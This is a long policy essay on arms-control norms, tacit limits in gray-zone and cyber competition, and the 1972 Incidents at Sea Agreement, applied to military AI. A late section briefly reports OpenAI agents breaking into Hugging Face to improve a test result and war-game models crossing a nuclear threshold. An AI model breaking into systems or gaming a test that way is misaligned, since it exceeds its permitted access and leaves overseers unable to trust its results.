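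At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders instead, and Germany could claim that it had kept to the wording. The drafters had imagined shells. When drafters don't know what form a weapon will take, a specific rule may describe the wrong design, while a rule broad enough to cover every design leaves everyone free to interpret it.

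Concordance is weak for a new weapon because nobody knows who will benefit from it. At the 1899 Hague conference, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval strategist, opposed the gas declaration partly because no gas shell was in practical use yet and the delegates would be voting in ignorance. The conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. William Crozier, another American delegate, had argued that aircraft might one day hit targets accurately enough to shorten wars. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not sign it. A government that might lead in a new weapon has a reason to put off agreeing to a ban, and there are no victims yet whose suffering could make the delay look shameful.

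Early rules sometimes succeed. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and more than a hundred states have joined the ban. It does not cover other military lasers, and no major army had come to depend on blinding weapons. This suggests that an early rule works best when it asks organisations to give up something they do not yet want. That condition still holds for automated nuclear launch, but no longer for AI-assisted espionage or targeting.

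### Grading the nuclear norm

The norm against using nuclear weapons is about as specific as a norm can be, since any nuclear explosion in war would break it. It has also been durable, lasting more than eighty years and surviving Eisenhower's efforts to remove it, but nobody has broken it, so nobody knows whether it would recover from a violation. Tannenwald argues in *The Great Unraveling* that a breach does not necessarily invalidate a norm, although increasing non-compliance erodes it over time. This is more hopeful than the view that one explosion would end the tradition by definition.

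Concordance is the weakest of the three. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), 122 states supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons and 70 have ratified it, but the nuclear powers have not joined. Of those powers, only China and India have a declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Tannenwald also found that nuclear states have major disagreements about what makes their relations stable, and that some were lowering the threshold for use.

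#### Surveys of the public

Researchers have used surveys to test whether ordinary people would object if their leaders broke the norm. This matters because fear of a public backlash is one way the norm is supposed to restrain leaders. Tannenwald, for example, thinks this fear helped stop Eisenhower from using nuclear weapons in Korea.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the first well-known experiment, *Atomic Aversion*, in 2013. They asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a laboratory where al-Qaeda was making nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that both strikes had a 90 percent chance of success, and others that the conventional strike had only a 70 or 45 percent chance. Roughly a fifth chose the nuclear strike when the odds were equal, and about half chose it when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. If respondents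 had regarded nuclear use as unthinkable, the odds should have made little difference.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States faced a dilemma like President Truman's in 1945. It could continue a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war. In one version the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and in another 2 million. In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 percent of respondents supported the strike that would kill 100,000 and almost 60 percent supported the one that would kill 2 million, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

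These figures show approval of a president's decision to strike, which is more common than a preference for striking. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that when respondents chose for themselves, they favoured the strike that killed 100,000 over the ground war but rated the one that killed 2 million as worse than the ground war. Some of the approval therefore came from people who would support a president even though they would have decided differently. Stanford News (2017) reports that Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour nuclear use.

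Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024. They ran fourteen versions, varying the number of American soldiers expected to die in the ground war and again setting civilian deaths at either 100,000 or 2 million. Respondents who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of them as expected American deaths rose. Even when the ground war was expected to kill only 100 American soldiers, there was significant support for a strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians, or 20,000 for each soldier saved. Support fell further when the scenario mentioned political tension at home and no troop losses.

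Support for a strike also depended on more than how many soldiers it would save. In some versions, the strike reduced the number of soldiers expected to die from 8,000 to zero, and in others from 20,000 to 12,000. Both saved 8,000 soldiers, but the second attracted less support. Later in the survey, the researchers offered both nuclear strikes alongside the ground war. Some people who had been appalled by the smaller strike came to see it as the lesser evil when the larger one was also an option. A leader who wanted public support for nuclear use might therefore get it by presenting a worse plan alongside the real one.

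Allies might not object as strongly as governments have assumed either. NSC 68, an American policy paper from 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of people in other countries would doubt that it was just (quoted in Schwartz 2024). Later experiments in the United States and India do not support this prediction. People supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country as much as use by their own, and between 37 and 54 percent approved even when a foreign country carried out the attack, according to Lawfare. However, the targets in those scenarios had no nuclear weapons.

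Other results are more encouraging. Goddard and Larkin describe follow-up studies in Britain, France and Israel. People there also accepted nuclear use when it was more effective, but they preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, and their support fell as civilian deaths rose. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran one of the American experiments with questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians had a significant effect. In a Russian survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, respondents rejected even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* points out that attitudes also shift with the arguments people read in the press.

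The surveys suggest that American voters would do little to prevent the use of nuclear weapons against a country that could not retaliate. They are much weaker evidence about the norm as a whole, because respondents chose in minutes, faced no consequences and knew that their side would win anyway. An official making a real decision would also have to consider retaliation, allies and what other states might do after a first use.

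#### The critique in *Nuclear Shibboleths*

Goddard and Larkin argue that these studies address the wrong question. Most test whether people follow practical calculations or moral norms, but each category contains explanations that lead to different predictions. These predictions clearly differ for precise, low-yield nuclear weapons. The American B61-12 bomb, for instance, can explode with a force of 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with older weapons, but might kill as few as 700 with precise ones. They stress that any nuclear weapon used on a city would still cause enormous destruction.

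| Why states refrain from nuclear use | Likely effect of precise weapons |
|---|---|
| The damage from retaliation would be too great | Use becomes more likely, because leaders expect less damage |
| Threats to retaliate are believable | Use becomes less likely, because a limited threat is easier to believe |
| Any nuclear use is wrong | No change |
| Killing civilians is wrong | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
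| People keep arguing over which norms apply | Either, depending on who wins the argument |

The last row is their main addition. They think earlier research treats norms as fixed rules that people either follow or break, when in practice people use one norm against another. Campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate. Supporters of the B61-12 can reply that this bomb is precise enough to meet the objection, and the moral line may then shift from separating nuclear and conventional weapons to separating precise and imprecise ones. They cite the norm against assassination as a precedent, which weakened after drones allowed governments to present targeted killing as self-defence that spared civilians.

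This critique shows a limit of Legro's measures. Nearly everyone can endorse a norm for different reasons, and a new technology can then divide them. A norm requiring human control over weapons could meet the same problem. If AI made fewer targeting mistakes than people do, a government could argue that protecting civilians required less human control.

### The UN's eleven cyber norms

Cyber norms are probably the closest precedent for AI norms, since both involve software, secrecy and private companies. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covers what governments discussing military AI can learn from cyber diplomacy.

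In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should, among other things, protect their own infrastructure, report software flaws responsibly and help other states that come under attack. They should also refrain from damaging another country's critical infrastructure, harming the teams that respond to cyber emergencies, or knowingly letting others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

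Concordance is high on paper. The UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms in December 2015, and UN members endorsed them again by consensus in 2021. States agreed easily partly because the norms are voluntary and can be interpreted in different ways.

The norm protecting emergency response teams is fairly clear, but the one on critical infrastructure is less specific. It forbids only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments disagree about how that law applies. Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical, so an attacker may not know which systems the victim considers protected.

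The norms have low durability. In the same month that the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut the power in part of Ukraine, and another attack caused a blackout in Kyiv a year later. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and disrupted ports, factories and hospitals, causing damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The United States and several allies blamed Russia's military for these operations and responded with public accusations, sanctions and criminal charges. In 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies so that it could disrupt them in a conflict. China denied this.

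Compliance is hard to measure because nobody knows how many attacks governments considered and rejected. Blackouts caused by hackers are still rare outside Ukraine, but that may be more because they are hard to cause and of limited value in peacetime than because of the norms. A government could reasonably cite the eleven norms in a complaint, but it would be unwise to rely on them instead of defending its power grid.

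### The US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft

The second cyber norm began in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. Spying for national security was still acceptable. The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopted the same principle two months later.

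Unusually, researchers had data from before and after this pledge. In 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It found that intrusions had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. At first sight, the norm had worked very well without a treaty or inspectors.

It is less clear that the pledge succeeded, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before it. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and it threatened sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military and fighting corruption, which probably reduced freelance hacking by officers. Some of the fall may have been only in detected intrusions, which are all that a company like FireEye can count, because Chinese operations increasingly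 passed to the civilian Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect.

The pledge did not stop the theft completely either. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts against seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping the promise.

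The pledge deserves a medium grade for specificity. It names a single practice, but it forbids theft only for certain purposes, and the victim cannot see the purpose. Even if Anthropic was right to link the 2025 espionage campaign to the Chinese state, whether the campaign broke the pledge depends on who was meant to receive the files. The pledge's concordance is fairly high, at least in public, and its durability is low.

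The episode partly fits Legro's argument. The largest change coincided with a reorganisation of the agencies that did the hacking, and the behaviour seems to have returned under an agency with different habits. But the threat of sanctions may have mattered just as much, and the data are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Grades for the proposed AI limits

The table grades the main candidates for a limit on AI. Its last column is based on Legro's own explanation and shows whether each limit suits the organisations that would have to keep it. The grades are our judgement.

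| Proposed limit | Specificity | Durability | Concordance | Fit with organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launch | Medium | Low | Medium | Good |
| Humans authorise any cyberattack on nuclear command | Medium | Low | Low | Good |
| No peacetime cyberattacks that shut down power or hospitals | High | Low | Medium | Mixed |
| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | Medium | Low | Medium | Poor |
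| Humans take part in major military decisions | Low | Low | Low | Poor |
| No AI project beyond a set level of capability | Low | Low | Low | Poor |

Every limit gets a low grade for durability, in most cases because it is new, as the nuclear norm once was. The infrastructure limit has existed in some form since 2015, but its grade is low because it has been violated repeatedly.

The norm of human control over nuclear launch rates highest overall. China and the United States have both endorsed it, and it suits nuclear forces, which work hard to prevent launches that their leaders have not ordered. It gets only a medium grade for specificity because it doesn't cover AI systems that might advise a president.

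A rule that a human must authorize any cyberattack on nuclear command scores similarly on fit, since few commanders would want software to start such an attack without them. Its concordance is low because no government has publicly adopted the rule.

The limit on shutting down power and hospitals is the most specific, because it is defined by a result that the victim can see. It has broad support in principle, but governments disagree about the law behind it. Cyber commands have little reason to cause a blackout in peacetime, but they train to cause one in war. That training pushes them toward breaking the limit, much as German submariners' training did in 1939.

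Many states support a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, but several of the countries that make such weapons oppose binding rules. Armies in Ukraine have found that a drone that steers itself can still hit its target after jamming cuts its radio link. An army that has learned this in combat is unlikely to give up such drones because of a resolution.

The understanding about major military decisions is vague and unwritten. It also conflicts with commanders' main reason for adopting AI, which is that it works faster than their staff.

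Capability limits get the lowest grades because there is no agreed way to measure capability, the leading governments have not endorsed a limit, and AI companies exist to build more capable systems. Companies have sometimes paused their own work after accidents, as OpenAI did in 2026, but a foreign government could not rely on such a pause as a limit because the company alone decides when to stop and when to resume.

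## Relying on unspoken limits in gray-zone competition

Most of the proposed limits on AI score poorly on concordance because governments have not explicitly agreed to them. Rivals have sometimes kept to limits they never stated, and AI powers might do the same. Such limits would have to form mainly in the gray zone, since most hostile uses of AI so far have fallen short of open war.

### How states compete in the gray zone

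*Mastering the Gray Zone* (Mazarr, 2015) defines gray-zone conflict as a coordinated campaign in which a state pursues political aims with mostly nonmilitary tools, tries to stay below the thresholds that would bring conventional war, and moves gradually instead of seeking a result by a certain date. Mazarr thinks this approach suits states that want to change the international order without losing their place in it, and states that are too weak to get their way by force.

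Gray-zone campaigns usually advance in small steps. If a Chinese platoon landed on a few rocks near the Spratly Islands, an American president could hardly justify a war over it, but enough such landings could change who controls the region. The defender must either let each step pass or threaten a war over something that looks trivial. The choice is harder when a government acts through fishing boats, militias or hackers, because it can claim that it gave no orders, and the victim loses time trying to prove otherwise.

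A state may also take what it wants before the other side can respond, which is known as a fait accompli. In War on the Rocks, Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States applies this idea to hacking and contrasts it with coercion. A threat can fail because the demand is unclear or the victim doubts that the attacker can carry it out, but a hacker who has already copied a weapon design needs nothing more from its owner.

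Elkus (2015), in *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here*, called the gray-zone concept hopelessly muddled because people applied it to everyone from the Islamic State to Vladimir Putin. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) agreed that a label for everything short of conventional war would be useless, but thought a narrower definition like Mazarr's could make it useful. Mazarr doubted that gray-zone methods always work, finding that a campaign has difficulty both avoiding a serious response and achieving significant results quickly.

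### Limits set by conduct in the Korean War

In tacit bargaining, rivals settle limits through conduct alone. Each side does some things, conspicuously avoids others, and watches whether its opponent does the same.

Schelling found an example of an unspoken limit in the Korean War. After China entered the war, the United States never bombed air bases in China. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria to bomb American targets first touched their wheels down on a North Korean airstrip, so that the raid counted as coming from North Korea. The touchdown had no obvious military value, but it made sense as a way of keeping to an unwritten rule.

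Fighter pilots seem to have followed a looser rule. In an American Heritage memoir, an American who monitored Soviet air force radio from Seoul recalls that Soviet, Chinese and North Korean fighters based in Manchuria sometimes dashed across the Yalu, the border river, to attack American planes. American bombers, however, could not strike the fighters' airfields.

Soviet airmen fought in Korea from November 1950 until the armistice in July 1953. The United States knew this, but neither government publicised it. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) that secrecy can help create lasting limits in war. According to a Lawfare review of his later book, great powers often knew about each other's covert operations and helped keep them secret to prevent wars from escalating. Voters who learned that Americans and Soviets were shooting at each other might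 have demanded a wider war. Unlike the nuclear line, an unspoken limit can therefore work when only the two governments can see whether it has held.

The rule about airfields gave enemy pilots a refuge, although China also left American bases in Japan alone. Schelling used a puzzle to show why people accept limits that favour the other side. Two players choose heads or tails without communicating. If both choose heads, player A wins $3 and player B wins $2. If both choose tails, the prizes are reversed, and if they differ, neither wins anything. Heads is the more conventional choice, and 15 of the 22 people who played as B chose it, even though they would have won more if both players had chosen tails. Schelling thought that armies may similarly keep to an unfair rule because, once they break it, they cannot be sure of finding another in time to stop the war from growing.

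Military Strategy Magazine objects that Schelling assumed rational opponents who would rather settle than suffer too much, and questions whether there is any bargaining if opponents do not act as though they are bargaining. In Korea, both sides treated the return of prisoners as non-negotiable while limiting the war in most other ways. The United States also had its own reasons to spare the airfields, including fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union. Perhaps each side made a prudent decision independently, and the two decisions happened to be compatible. The touchdowns are the best evidence against this, if Schelling described them correctly, because a pilot thinking only of his mission would have flown straight to the target.

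### China and the Philippines in the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters where the Philippines has the sole right to fish and drill under the international law of the sea. An international tribunal ruled against China's claim in 2016, and China rejected the ruling. The two countries confront each other most often at two reefs, Scarborough Shoal and Second Thomas Shoal.

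China took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012 without firing a shot. In April the crew of a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there, but unarmed Chinese patrol ships blocked them. The Philippines replaced the warship with a coast guard vessel to calm the dispute. In June it withdrew its ships, believing that China had agreed to do the same, but Chinese ships stayed and have controlled access ever since.

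The Philippines acted first at Second Thomas Shoal, where its navy deliberately ran an old landing ship, the Sierra Madre, aground in 1999 and has kept a few marines on board since. The ship is still a commissioned warship, so an attack on it could bring in the United States under a 1951 defence treaty. It is a tripwire of the kind Altman recommends.

China and the Philippines both avoid certain acts, such as firing guns at each other's vessels. China mostly keeps its navy behind its coast guard ships and fishing militia, and it has not tried to board the Sierra Madre or tow it away. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in May 2024 that Philippine ships would not use water cannon, and his military preferred to deliver supplies to the marines without an American escort.

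The unspoken limit on force short of gunfire has loosened considerably since 2014. That year, Chinese ships blocked supply boats by steering into their path. In November 2021 they used water cannon on the boats, and in March 2024 the water shattered a windscreen and injured sailors. On 17 June 2024, Chinese coast guards carrying knives and axes seized and damaged Philippine navy dinghies, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

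Less than three weeks earlier, Marcos had said that a deliberate act that killed a Filipino would be very close to an act of war. That red line was clear, but it left China free to do anything short of killing someone. After the June clash, one senior Philippine official suggested it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident. Marcos later called it deliberate but said it was not an armed attack, and he did not invoke the treaty.

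In July 2024 the two governments reached an unpublished "provisional understanding" on supply missions. They disagreed within days about whether the Philippines had promised to give notice of each mission. Still, supplies got through without another clash of that kind. The unspoken limit had failed to protect the supply boats, and the governments had to negotiate to restore some order.

China continued to put pressure on the Philippines elsewhere in the South China Sea. On 11 August 2025 a Chinese navy destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel near Scarborough Shoal. Using a destroyer in the chase weakened the custom of keeping warships back. In September China announced a nature reserve at the shoal, and in December its water cannon injured three Filipino fishermen near Sabina Shoal.

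At the start of 2026 the marines were still aboard the Sierra Madre and the two sides still avoided gunfire, but water cannon and ramming had become routine. The limit that survived was on shooting at all, which is a difference in kind, while the limits that were broken concerned matters of degree, namely how close a ship may come or how hard a jet of water may hit.

### Constant contact in cyberspace

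The most developed recent theory of unspoken limits concerns hacking. Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, three American strategists, call it cyber persistence theory. They argue that rivals are in constant contact because their networks are connected, and that a series of well-planned intrusions can shift power between them without a war. They conclude that a state that waits for an attack will keep losing ground, so it should operate continuously in and around its rivals' networks and disrupt their operations early. Each side is supposed to learn what the other will tolerate through repeated encounters. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted this approach in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

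In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) borrow Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", in which enemies accept limits on a fight without necessarily sharing a full understanding of them. They think states have tacitly accepted a ceiling on cyber competition that excludes any operation with effects equivalent to an armed attack. This ceiling is lower than the usual upper limit of the gray zone. Some writers, for example, count the American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1965–66, which involved more than 40,000 troops, as a gray-zone operation.

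Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote in 2019 that states were still working out which acts were acceptable below the level of armed conflict. They warned that some states might try to make very disruptive attacks seem legitimate, that a misunderstanding might lead to escalation, and that a state that kept losing might turn to armed force.

The theory makes two claims: that states observe a ceiling, and that constant operations teach them more precise limits below it.

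#### Evidence on retaliation

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen studied 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They reported that only 89, about a third, led to cyber retaliation within a year. In 54 of those cases the response was minor, such as defacing a website. Of the other 35 responses, 25 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations. The retaliation figure needs some caution because a chart in the paper also gives 89 as the number of disruptions, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

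The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the same dataset, with 433 incidents up to 2020. Espionage accounted for 61 percent of them. The researchers rated severity from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (an attack that directly causes mass death), and no incident scored above 6.

Both versions include only incidents that somebody discovered and traced to a state. Retaliation is often secret, so the true rate could be higher. Governments also answer hacking with sanctions or criminal charges, which a count of cyber responses leaves out. An article in Lawfare supports tacit bargaining but disputes the idea of an agreed competition confined to cyberspace, and the use of sanctions and charges is a good reason to doubt that idea too.

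#### Agreement or weak weapons

The figures are consistent with an unspoken limit on escalation, but states may also rarely escalate with cyberweapons because doing so achieves so little. The Cato Institute paper found that only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4 percent, appeared to win even a temporary political concession. In all 11, the attacker had also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

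The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer has suggested that this is because hackers can rarely make an operation fast, powerful and controllable at once, since improving one usually makes the others worse. A quick attack tends to do less damage, and a powerful one may take years to prepare or may spread to the wrong victims.

Russia had little reason to spare Ukrainian networks after it invaded in February 2022. It disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the first day, yet its hacking did far less damage than its missiles. This is rough evidence that cyberattacks do limited damage because the weapons are weak, rather than because states observe unspoken limits. The Chinese group that American agencies found in energy and water networks is a less clear case. It held back from causing damage, which could reflect an unspoken limit, but it may have been saving its access for a war.

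#### Whether states are learning

The second claim has less support. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, found no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years of the American strategy. They suggest that any apparent calm may simply reflect the great powers' general reluctance to attack one another. The Cato Institute data end two years before the strategy began, so the strategy cannot have caused the restraint recorded in those data. More recent figures are mixed. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance* reports that operations against targets in the European Union rose by 16 percent in 2024, while those it tracked elsewhere fell by 6.3 percent.

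Attacks might have increased faster without the strategy, as a supporter can fairly reply. But Healey and Snyder also suggest that rivals may learn little about each other's limits because they disagree about which acts belong to the contest. US intelligence agencies concluded that Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he blamed the United States for the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore finance, and for the Olympic doping scandal. If so, he was retaliating for things that Americans did not regard as attacks by their government, and they could hardly have learned a limit from his response.

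Healey and Snyder expect unspoken limits to hold better when rivals want a profitable share of a contest than when each wants to dominate it. In 2026 a senior Pentagon official said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Such language makes it harder for a rival to believe that accepting the current limits will remain safe. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) concluded that tacit interaction would not produce common rules by itself, and called for explicit bargaining as well.

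### Whether ambiguity helps

A vague limit gives leaders room to back down. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet, a wave of cyberattacks hit Turkish banks and government websites, which was much less dangerous than a missile strike. interface's *Cyber Red Flags* describes such operations as "pressure relief", meaning limited acts that reduce tension without settling the dispute. Ambiguity also helped the Philippines in June 2024. If it had promised to treat any injury as an armed attack, Marcos would have had to choose between a possible war and a public retreat.

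The same vagueness lets a determined rival keep advancing. Each act that goes unanswered becomes normal, and the next one looks like a small addition to it. Ambiguity can also be one side's deliberate choice. Schelling pointed out that a government might refuse to discuss limits so that its enemy will fear that any war would be total. That can prevent a war, but if one starts anyway, the two sides will not have worked out where to stop.

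RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* recommends that governments balance ambiguity against credible signals when they set red lines. Events in the South China Sea suggest how they might do so. Ambiguity was useful there in the days after a single clash, when leaders needed a way out, but it did damage over ten years because no single step seemed to call for a response. A government could therefore stay vague about how it will respond to one incident while keeping a careful record of the whole series, so that it notices when its rival has changed what counts as normal.

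### How AI would strain unspoken limits

Tacit bargaining depends on officials having time to interpret what a rival has done. Kahn observed that rivals in agreed battles need "interactions and time" to understand each other's views. AI makes interactions far more frequent but may leave officials less time to understand them. If attackers and defenders both automated their work, they might exchange hundreds of moves before any official had read a report of the first.

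Restraint can also be harder to notice when a government runs many operations at once. The United States could show restraint in Korea by not attacking a few well-known airfields. But if a government runs a thousand AI agents against a rival's networks and withdraws two hundred, the rival may never notice. A government could also add agents month by month, much as China gradually increased the pressure on supply boats.

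The greatest difficulty may be that AI agents have to be told about a limit. The Chinese pilots presumably understood why they were landing in North Korea, but an AI system told to reach a target by the shortest route would have no reason to land on the way. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face just to get a better test result. Payne's war games are also discouraging, since his models could recognise a nuclear threshold and still cross it.

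Governments can write an unspoken limit into their AI agents' instructions and restrict the agents' access to the systems it protects. Each state would then have an explicit rule, although the limit would remain tacit between them. Officials would first have to put the limit into words, and agencies that had interpreted it differently might find that they disagreed.

Governments may also find it harder to keep silent about each other's actions. Washington and Moscow could keep quiet about Soviet pilots because they held nearly all the evidence. Private companies now discover many intrusions and have their own reasons to publish what they find, as Anthropic did in November 2025. Once the public knows, a government that wanted to overlook an intrusion may have to respond.

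The effect of AI also depends on why cyber conflict has been mild. If the reason is that cyber weapons have been weak, better ones could end the restraint. Maschmeyer thought hackers were held back because they had to give up power or control to gain speed, and AI may help them avoid that trade-off. Healey and Snyder think AI makes a cyber version of mutual assured destruction slightly more plausible, because it increases both vulnerability and offensive power. If states have instead been observing an unspoken limit, that limit could survive better weapons, as the line against using nuclear weapons did.

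Limits defined by a visible result, such as a death or a long blackout, still look the most likely to survive. Finer limits, on how many networks an AI agent may enter or what it may leave behind, require rivals to learn slowly from each other, and there is little evidence of such learning even among human hackers.

### Signs that an unspoken limit is failing

An unspoken limit ends without an announcement. A government that relies on one can watch for the following signs that it is ending, although any of them may have an innocent explanation.

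- Acts that used to be exceptional become routine, as water cannon did in the South China Sea. With AI, the equivalent might be agents that once copied files and now regularly alter them.
- Victims start to play down violations in order to avoid responding.
- Different forces get involved. A warship joins a coast guard chase, or a military unit takes over network access that an intelligence agency had used for spying.
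- Retaliation moves to a new place or takes a new form. Schelling warned that this can look like a declaration of independence from the old rules, and that the other side may not be able to tell what the new ones are.
- Leaders stop talking about gaining an advantage and start talking about dominance.
- One side publicises what both had been keeping quiet, which may mean that it no longer wants the option of backing down.
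- After an apparent accident, the side responsible does not return to its earlier conduct. If a government's agents cross a limit by mistake and it leaves them where they are, its rival has good reason to treat the mistake as a decision.

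## Writing rules of conduct for constant contact

Rivals whose forces meet every day can agree on written rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave at close quarters without settling why either side is there. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for their navies in 1972, and some analysts now want something similar for AI.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships shadowed each other in the 1960s to collect intelligence and often to intimidate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aircraft passed close to one another, ships bumped and crews made threatening movements. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped against the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan two days in a row. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later, a Soviet bomber flew low past the American carrier Essex and crashed into the Norwegian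 Sea, killing its crew. In November 1970, the Soviet Union agreed to talks. The same month, one of its destroyers collided with the British carrier Ark Royal and two Soviet sailors died.

Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet navy chief, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement at a summit in Moscow later that month. It applies on and over the high seas and mainly regulates three kinds of behaviour.

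- Manoeuvre: ships must stay well clear of one another and must not hinder the other side's formations. A ship may watch another, but only from a distance that avoids the risk of collision, and it must not "embarrass" the other ship, which in naval language means hampering its movements.
- Signals: ships in sight of each other must use flags, sounds and lights to show what they are about to do. Each government must also warn mariners of dangerous activities, as a rule three to five days ahead.
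- Simulated attacks: crews must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, launch objects towards it or shine searchlights on its bridge. Pilots must not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.

The two governments soon added a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships, such as fishing boats and merchant vessels. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1973) records that the protocol took effect on 22 May 1973, the day they signed it.

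The agreement also created a channel between the two navies. The US Navy reports collisions and other incidents to the Soviet (now Russian) naval attaché in Washington, and the Russian navy reports them to the American attaché in Moscow. Officers from both sides were to meet every year to review the incidents. A captain's complaint could therefore reach the other navy without publicity, and sailors could treat it as a question of seamanship. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

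Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships. The Americans refused, and a committee set up to study the idea never produced any figures. So a captain following another ship must judge what distance is safe. This rule is imprecise by Altman's tests, but it draws on collision rules and habits of seamanship that both navies already shared. The bans on aiming weapons require less judgement, because it is easier to tell whether a gun is pointed at another ship.

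### What the agreement achieved

The usual figures, which come from US Navy officials, are more than a hundred incidents a year in the late 1960s and about forty a year in the early 1980s. That would be a fall of roughly 60 percent, but the figures are rough because they are one navy's count and officers may not have applied the same standard in both periods. The annual reviews also gave each navy a reason to record incidents it might once have ignored, which would make the real fall larger.

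It is hard to prove that the agreement caused the fall. Relations between the two governments improved in the early 1970s, the Vietnam War ended, and Soviet captains gained experience of sailing far from home. Any of these could have reduced incidents. But the Soviet navy also spent much more time on distant seas in the 1970s than in the 1960s, so incidents might have been expected to rise. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), and most later writers have agreed.

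The Soviet Union and the United States could accept the agreement largely because it regulated how their navies behaved without limiting their forces. Neither navy had to give up a ship, a mission or an area of sea, and each could keep spying on the other. The two countries were competing to build the stronger fleet, and talks to limit that competition would probably have gone on for years.

Both navies also wanted the rules. Legro's explanation of the Second World War norms fits well here, because no navy's way of winning a war depends on bumping into other ships in peacetime. A captain who took risks also endangered his own ship and crew, so he had a reason to be careful even if nobody in Moscow or Washington would ever have punished him.

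Breaches were also visible. A crew could see and photograph a gun turning towards them, and they knew which navy it belonged to. At the annual review, officers could argue over the photographs instead of over whether anything had happened. Most of the proposed limits on AI, by contrast, would depend on records held by the side accused of breaking them.

The rules did not stop deliberate harassment. In April 1984 the Soviet carrier Minsk fired signal flares at the American frigate Harold E. Holt and hit it several times. The rules also did not cover disputes over where ships were allowed to be. On 12 February 1988 the American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The United States said international law gave warships a right of innocent passage, which is passage that does not threaten the coastal state.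 The Soviet Union said its own rules allowed no such passage there, and two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American ones.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was slight. The agreement could not have prevented the collisions, because it applied to the high seas and the Soviet captains were enforcing what they regarded as a border. The two governments settled the legal question in September 1989 with a joint statement on innocent passage. Diplomats and lawyers had to negotiate it separately, because the sailors' rules had assumed that both ships had a right to be there.

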